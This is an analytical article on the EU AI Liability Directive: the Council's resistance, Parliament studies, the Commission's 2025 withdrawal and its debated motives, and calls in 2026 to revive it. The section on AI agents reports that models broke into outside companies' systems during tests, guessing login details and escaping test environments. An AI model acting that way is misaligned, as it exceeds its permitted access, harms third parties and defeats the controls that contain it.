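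The working party discussed the paper on 11 November. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*, reported that a large share of governments saw no added value in the directive and that France, Italy and Denmark were particularly vocal in trying to stop it. Some governments wanted to wait until the overlapping laws applied, and complaints about complexity continued. Italy and Denmark had not gone this far in their written comments, which discussed how to limit the presumption. Simplification had not won over the sceptics, which suggests that complexity was not the decisive objection for many of them.

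### The Parliament's study of September 2024

While governments were looking for ways to cut the text, the Parliament received advice to expand it. The Legal Affairs Committee had asked for a second impact assessment, and the Parliament's research service published Hacker's study on 19 September 2024. It found the range of options in the Commission's own assessment incomplete and the cost-benefit analysis too short, particularly on strict liability. Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability* lists options that the study found neglected, including strict liability with a cap on damages and a full but rebuttable reversal of the burden of proof.

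Hacker proposed applying the rules for high-risk systems to a new category of "high-impact" systems, which would also cover autonomous vehicles, AI used in more kinds of insurance, and general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. For general-purpose systems, a breach of the AI Act's safety rules would trigger the presumption of causation. Hacker also suggested ways to share the cost among the companies that build and supply a system, for example by presuming equal shares or banning contract terms that stop a smaller firm from recovering money from its supplier.

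His largest proposal was to replace the directive with a regulation on liability for software in general. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so it would avoid 27 different transpositions, and covering all software would avoid disputes over what counts as AI. MediaLaws argued that the "excessively difficult" test would be hard to extend to ordinary software, because courts were supposed to apply it by looking at features such as autonomy and opacity, which ordinary software may lack.

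In *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*, Stieffatre linked the study's discussion of strict liability to the Parliament's 2020 request. The study itself was more cautious. It weighed simpler compensation and better incentives for companies against the risks of deterring innovation and encouraging vexatious lawsuits, and recommended a more detailed assessment. For banned systems it went further, proposing either strict liability or presumptions that the defendant could not rebut.

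The study made a good case that the product rules left gaps, but it was not an independent second opinion. Hacker had criticised the proposal as half-hearted since 2022, and several of the study's recommendations, such as the lower threshold for disclosure, came from his earlier paper. The timing was also awkward, because Denmark cited the idea of a software liability law as a reason not to go beyond the rebuttable presumption.

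A later study commissioned by the Parliament also found that the EU needed common rules. Like the Parliament's earlier study, it did not support the Commission's proposal as it stood, but its criticism was harsher. MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) reports that the study considered the original directive worse than no legislation and recommended strict liability for high-risk systems instead.

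### Voss's timetable and Złotowski's opinion

Axel Voss, the rapporteur, wanted to continue with the directive. He argued that common rules would help companies that faced 27 national liability laws, and denied that the rules would create an administrative problem. His adviser Kai Zenner argued in *AI Liability Directive: Why the EU needs it* (2025) that European AI might not be as fast as its competitors, but that trust in it would stimulate demand.

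Members of the Legal Affairs Committee disagreed about whether common rules were needed when they discussed the proposal on 5 December 2024. On 21 January 2025 Zenner published a timetable, which Stieffatre reported in *Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus*. A six-week consultation would open on 3 February, the draft report would follow on 4 June, and members could table amendments until July. After another consultation in October, the committee would vote in January 2026 and the full Parliament in February. Poland, which had taken over the Council presidency from Hungary, also wanted to continue work. The committee held a hearing on 30 January that included a presentation of Hacker's study. Twelve days later the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal.

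The Internal Market Committee was meanwhile preparing an opinion for the Legal Affairs Committee. Its rapporteur, Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member of the conservative ECR group, proposed rejecting the directive outright. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* describes the committee's debate on 28 January. Złotowski said that new legislation would harm business and that the EU should first study the full effect of the Product Liability Directive. Hahn called the proposal "profoundly unnecessary". Jorge Martín Frías, a Spanish member of the right-wing Patriots for Europe group, blamed Europe's lag in innovation on its tendency to regulate. The Social Democrats and the radical left supported the directive as an extension of consumer rights. Voss also defended it, but said he would consider dropping it if it could not be made useful to companies,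 consumers or member states.

The draft opinion set out the case against the directive in more detail. According to Werner (2025), in *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*, it called the directive "premature and unnecessary" for these reasons:

- The AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already imposed new duties, and nobody had yet seen their effects.
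- National tort law already allowed people to claim damages for harm caused by AI.
- The Commission's impact assessment relied on hypothetical scenarios instead of real data.
- Companies, especially small ones, would face procedural burdens and more lawsuits, including some paid for by outside investors.
- Only 8% of EU businesses used AI in 2023, up 0.4 percentage points since 2021, and new liability rules could keep the EU from its target of 75% by 2030.
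- It was unclear which systems the directive would cover, because the Commission still had to issue guidelines on the definition of an "AI system".

The point about hypothetical scenarios is fair, and the Commission never had a good answer to it. The adoption figures are much weaker evidence, because they show slow growth under the national laws that the opinion considered sufficient, but not whether common rules would have made companies more or less willing to use AI. The definition was a real but temporary problem, since the AI Act already defined an AI system and the guidelines were only meant to explain how to apply that definition.

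After the Commission announced the withdrawal, the committee's members voted on 18 February to keep working on the liability rules, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*. The work continued under a rapporteur who wanted the proposal to disappear, which Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, directive on artificial intelligence liability given fragile reprieve* called a singular situation. On 20 May the committee adopted the opinion by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The committee asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting the directive, and recommended collecting evidence on how the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive worked before considering any further law.

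## The withdrawal of 2025: the stated reason, the suspected reason and the reactions

Every year the European Commission publishes a work programme, which lists the laws it plans to propose and the pending proposals it plans to withdraw. The AI Liability Directive was a very late addition to the 2025 withdrawals. A leaked draft of the programme's annexes (European Commission, *Commission work programme 2025*, 2025) still listed it as number 57 among the pending proposals. The draft listed 28 withdrawals under a note that read "Additional files under consideration will be added". Comte (2025) reports in *Plan to abandon FIDA file shows EU Commission is serious about competitiveness* that lobbyists and consultants discovered the leak on Monday 10 February.

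The Commission published the programme the next evening, as Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive* reported. The final annexes, the European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), list 37 withdrawals, and the AI Liability Directive is number 32. The Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason. It added, without setting a deadline, that it would assess "whether another proposal should be tabled" or another type of approach chosen. It used the same sentence for a proposed regulation on standard-essential patents, which protect inventions that a product must use to meet a technical standard, so the promise looks like a stock phrase.

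Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme in Strasbourg, said that the listed proposals were "stuck sometimes for many years" and that the Commission seriously doubted they would advance in 2025. Kroet (2025), in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*, also reported his offer that the Commission might keep a proposal if the Parliament and the Council undertook to work on it extensively over the next year. "Many years" describes some of the other proposals better, such as one on equal treatment from 2008. The AI Liability Directive was less than two and a half years old and had spent most of that time waiting for the AI Act.

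The Commission had announced only that it intended to withdraw the directive within six months, although headlines that week called it withdrawn. The commissioners approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025. Spokespeople confirmed it later that summer, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The notice appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October, and the Council's secretariat sent it to the national governments a week later (Council of the European Union, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals*, 2025).

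That notice, the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), gave no new reason and referred readers to the February annex. It listed only 32 of the annex's 37 entries. The equal treatment proposal was one of the five left out, although the Commission had described it in February as blocked. So a proposal on the February list could still escape withdrawal, and the supporters of the AI Liability Directive had about five months to change the Commission's mind.

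### Vance's speech and the leaked draft

On 11 February, hours before the Commission published its programme, US Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill AI innovation. Datta and Hartmann (2025) connected the two events the same day in a Euractiv article, *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*. Most readers would probably take the headline as an explanation, though it gives only the order of events. In *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, ITPro dated the decision to the day after the speech and warned that the Commission might appear to be following the US, but saw every indication that the decision was more than a reaction.

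A draft circulating on Monday did not include the directive among its withdrawals, Vance spoke on Tuesday, and the directive was on the final list by that evening. The timing suggests that the speech may have tipped the decision, but it is equally consistent with officials simply finishing the list before a fixed presentation date. The note in the draft shows that the list was incomplete before Vance spoke, but not that the AI Liability Directive was already one of the "additional files".

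Between the draft and the final version of the withdrawal list, the Commission added eleven proposals and removed two. Nine of the eleven dated from 2018 or earlier and dealt with matters such as VAT, sovereign bonds and the return of migrants. A speech about AI cannot explain why the Commission added those nine. The AI Liability Directive and the patents regulation were the only recent additions, which suggests that somebody picked them deliberately, while the rest of the list was mostly a clear-out. The speech does not obviously explain the patents regulation either.

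None of this rules out American influence. The US government could have made its views known privately weeks earlier, and the date of a public speech is not evidence for or against that. But no published Commission document attributes the decision to the US, and the commissioners who have explained it all gave other reasons. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Financial Times that the Commission wanted to make the EU more competitive by cutting red tape, according to Dataconomy. Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump* dates the interview to the Friday of the same week. Her denial is weak evidence, because she would have been unlikely to admit giving in to US pressure.

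Politicians who blame the US have not produced evidence either. In October 2026 Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the Parliament, urged the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" President Trump, according to Stanciuc. The accusation concerns the Commission's general direction, and van Sparrentak was not involved in the decision. Confirming Euractiv's suggestion would take internal messages from 10 and 11 February or testimony from someone who edited the list.

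### Deadlock and simplification

The evidence for deadlock in the Council is much better and predates the speech. France had asked to end the negotiations, and many governments had told the working party in November 2024 that they saw no added value in the directive. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, also cited this deadlock when he answered for the Commission in the Parliament on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) quotes him as saying that there was "a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward". Síkela added that the Parliament and the Council had not reached an agreement and that nobody expected one soon. By his account, the governments had stopped a directive that the Commission supported.

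The deadlock explanation is accurate about the governments' mood but incomplete. The Parliament and the Council had not agreed because neither had adopted a negotiating position. Poland, which held the Council presidency, was willing to continue, and the Parliament's lead committee had a timetable running to early 2026. Deadlock also cannot explain why the Commission added the directive to its withdrawal list at the last moment, because the Council's position had not changed since the draft.

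Simplification explains the timing better. Agence Europe's *Work programme for 2025 focused on simplifying EU rules* described cutting rules as already the priority of the draft programme. LexisNexis' *EU to withdraw AI Liability Directive unless Parliament and Council commit* (2025) reports that the directive was added to the list "at the eleventh hour" as part of this effort, after pressure from Virkkunen. If that is right, the decisive push came from the commissioner who later defended the withdrawal in public, though what persuaded her remains unclear.

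The official wording reveals little about why the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive. The draft work programme would have dropped a regulation on access to financial data because it was "not aligned with Commission's current objectives" and would burden companies. *Financial data access regulation retained in EU Commission's final work program* (Comte, 2025) reports that the final programme kept that regulation. That left only two reasons for withdrawal on the final list, that a proposal was obsolete or that the Commission saw no prospect of agreement. The AI Liability Directive was plainly not obsolete, so "no foreseeable agreement" was the only reason left to give, whatever the Commission's motive.

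The most likely account combines the two explanations. Opposition in the Council made the directive easy to drop, and the wish to simplify gave the Commission a reason to drop it then. Vance's speech may have made the decision easier, but these two factors are enough to explain it. Frattone similarly wrote in Verfassungsblog in May 2025 that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the directive's prospects had been poor before the summit.

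### A "strategic mistake", or time to see how the AI Act works

Axel Voss, the Parliament's rapporteur, had started a consultation on the directive that same month. He told Euronews that the plan to withdraw it was a "strategic mistake" that would bring legal uncertainty and "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech". Two weeks earlier, he had been willing to consider dropping the directive if nobody could make it useful.

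Voss suspected industry more than Washington. In IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, he said that the answer "likely lies in pressure from industry lobbyists" and that the Commission had "caved". He was inferring a motive and described no particular meeting or request. Industry associations had openly asked for the proposal to be withdrawn, but several governments also wanted it gone. Peter Craddock, a partner at the law firm Keller and Heckman, took the news more calmly and thought it better to forgo the debate than to pull legislation after its adoption.

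Voss's group, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was split. At the Internal Market Committee's meeting on 18 February, Andreas Schwab, another German member of the group, supported the withdrawal. Kroet reported that he wanted to concentrate on the AI Act and "see again in two years from now" whether Europe needed separate liability rules. Kosma Złotowski, the committee's rapporteur, welcomed the Commission's decision, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads*.

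On the other side, Marc Angel, a Socialist from Luxembourg, read out a statement from Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the AI Act. Benifei called the decision "disappointing" and said that pressure was coming from "global allies" as well as from industry. Van Sparrentak said that the Commission had never meant the proposal "to bully companies" and that it would have protected small firms as well as individuals. The technology industry and the consumer organisations repeated their earlier positions.

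Schwab made the most reasonable argument for waiting, because he set a limit of two years, ending in February 2027. But EU lawmakers later postponed a core part of the AI Act in the AI omnibus, a package meant to simplify the Act, so there will be less experience to judge by at that point than he had reason to expect. Experience with the Act would in any case show whether companies comply with it, but little about whether victims can prove a claim.

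### Virkkunen before the Legal Affairs Committee

On 9 April 2025 the Legal Affairs Committee asked Virkkunen to explain the decision. She said that the directive would not have produced uniform rules, because member states implement directives in different ways, and that she preferred regulations (reported by Kroet in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*). She also wanted the EU to implement the AI Act fully and simplify its existing digital rules before proposing anything new.

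The first argument is correct about this directive, which left most of liability law to the member states. But it is an odd defence of the withdrawal, because dropping the directive left all the national differences in place, and anyone who objects to them should want a stronger EU law. Hacker's study for the Parliament had recommended a regulation seven months earlier, and the Commission's own annex allowed for a new proposal. Only the second argument, about putting the AI Act first, supports having no liability law for the time being.

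Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, said he was "very puzzled" by the Commission's reasons and insisted it should have consulted the Parliament and the Council. Voss accepted that simplification was the trend but said the single market needed liability rules anyway. Svenja Hahn, the German liberal, and Diego Solier, a Spanish member of the conservative ECR group, supported the Commission. Hahn argued that product liability and national law already gave consumers enough ways to claim.

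Earlier that week, civil society and consumer groups had written to Virkkunen asking for new AI liability rules to fill "legal gaps".

Voss and Benifei tried a different approach in a letter to Virkkunen, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect* reported that they proposed putting an updated directive into the next digital simplification package, which the Commission had announced for the end of 2025. The idea was shrewd because one set of liability rules could replace some of the differences among 27 national ones, and it had backing from both the centre-right and the centre-left. But it would have added a law through a package designed to reduce legislation, and the AI omnibus relaxed the AI Act instead.

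### The July 2025 study and the lawsuit that never came

The Parliament published another study on 24 July 2025, eight days after the commissioners approved the withdrawal. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*, the study found that neither the revised Product Liability Directive nor the AI Liability Directive dealt adequately with the risks of high-risk AI systems, and it recommended a separate strict liability regime for them.

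People who wanted an EU law could cite the study's finding that the product rules were not enough, while the Commission could point out that the study found the withdrawn directive inadequate too. Governments that had resisted a rebuttable presumption were unlikely to accept the study's proposal of liability without fault.

The Parliament could still have gone to court. The main precedent is *Council v Commission*, case C-409/13, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in April 2015. The Commission had withdrawn a proposal on financial assistance to countries outside the EU because the Parliament and the Council were about to change it in a way the Commission rejected. The Court upheld that withdrawal but held that the Commission may not use withdrawal as a veto over the legislative process. Even before the Council has acted on a proposal, the Commission must give the Parliament and the Council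 its reasons for withdrawing it, and must support those reasons with convincing evidence or arguments if either institution sues.

A case over the AI Liability Directive would have tested these limits in a different situation, since nobody had yet amended the proposal. The Parliament could have argued that the Commission had acted before lawmakers had a chance to agree, and that one line in an annex was a weak justification. The Commission could have pointed to the governments' written comments and to the request by the Parliament's own Internal Market Committee to reject the proposal. A judge would have had difficulty calling the Commission's prediction that lawmakers would not agree unfounded. Even if the Parliament had won, the directive would only have gone back to the same reluctant governments.

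According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*, the committee ended the matter on 3 December 2025 by rejecting a proposal to sue. The same committee had questioned Virkkunen in April, and its rapporteur had called the withdrawal a mistake.

### AI agents and the calls for revival in 2026

Interest in liability returned in 2026 after AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of outside companies. In September, Google said that one of its Gemini models had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging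 Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Commission opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic.

These incidents raised the question of who pays when a system causes harm during testing, before it is sold. Jahangir (2026) discussed this with Benifei in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview published on 18 October. Benifei argued for new rules on the grounds that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation, particularly when a system acts autonomously. In written question E-10-2026-003743, Members of the Parliament also asked the Commission to revive the directive.

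The demand came up again in the plenary debate of 22 October in which Síkela defended the Commission. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that would also cover the development and testing of AI. She compared AI to a phone charger, saying that nobody hesitates to hold the manufacturer liable when one explodes in someone's house. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

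Van Sparrentak's version fits the incidents better than the 2022 text does. If one of the three companies that Gemini entered wanted compensation for its losses, the revised Product Liability Directive would not help, because only natural persons can claim under it. The AI Liability Directive was open to companies, but the company would have had to prove that Google was at fault, perhaps for setting up the test carelessly. The disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model in an internal test would probably not have counted as one. The company might have benefited from the presumption of causation if a court had found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. Reviving the 2022 text would therefore fill only part of the gap that prompted the calls.

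Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, said that the Greens and Socialists seemed to be living on "a completely different planet". She argued that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules and that Europe could shape global standards only if it also led in developing AI. Síkela also pointed to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive, but claimed only that they covered certain aspects of liability. His position is easier to defend, because parts of the AI Act do not yet apply and none of it provides compensation for a company hacked by an AI agent. Lagodinsky replied that agents escaping their test environments were a reason for stronger safeguards.

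The supporters of new rules also want different things. Agius Saliba asked for the directive, van Sparrentak for a broader act, and Voss for an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Voss's plan would include compulsory testing before AI systems reach the market, notification of incidents and liability requirements. It would need support from many governments outside the EU as well as the 27 member states, which could not agree on a rebuttable presumption.
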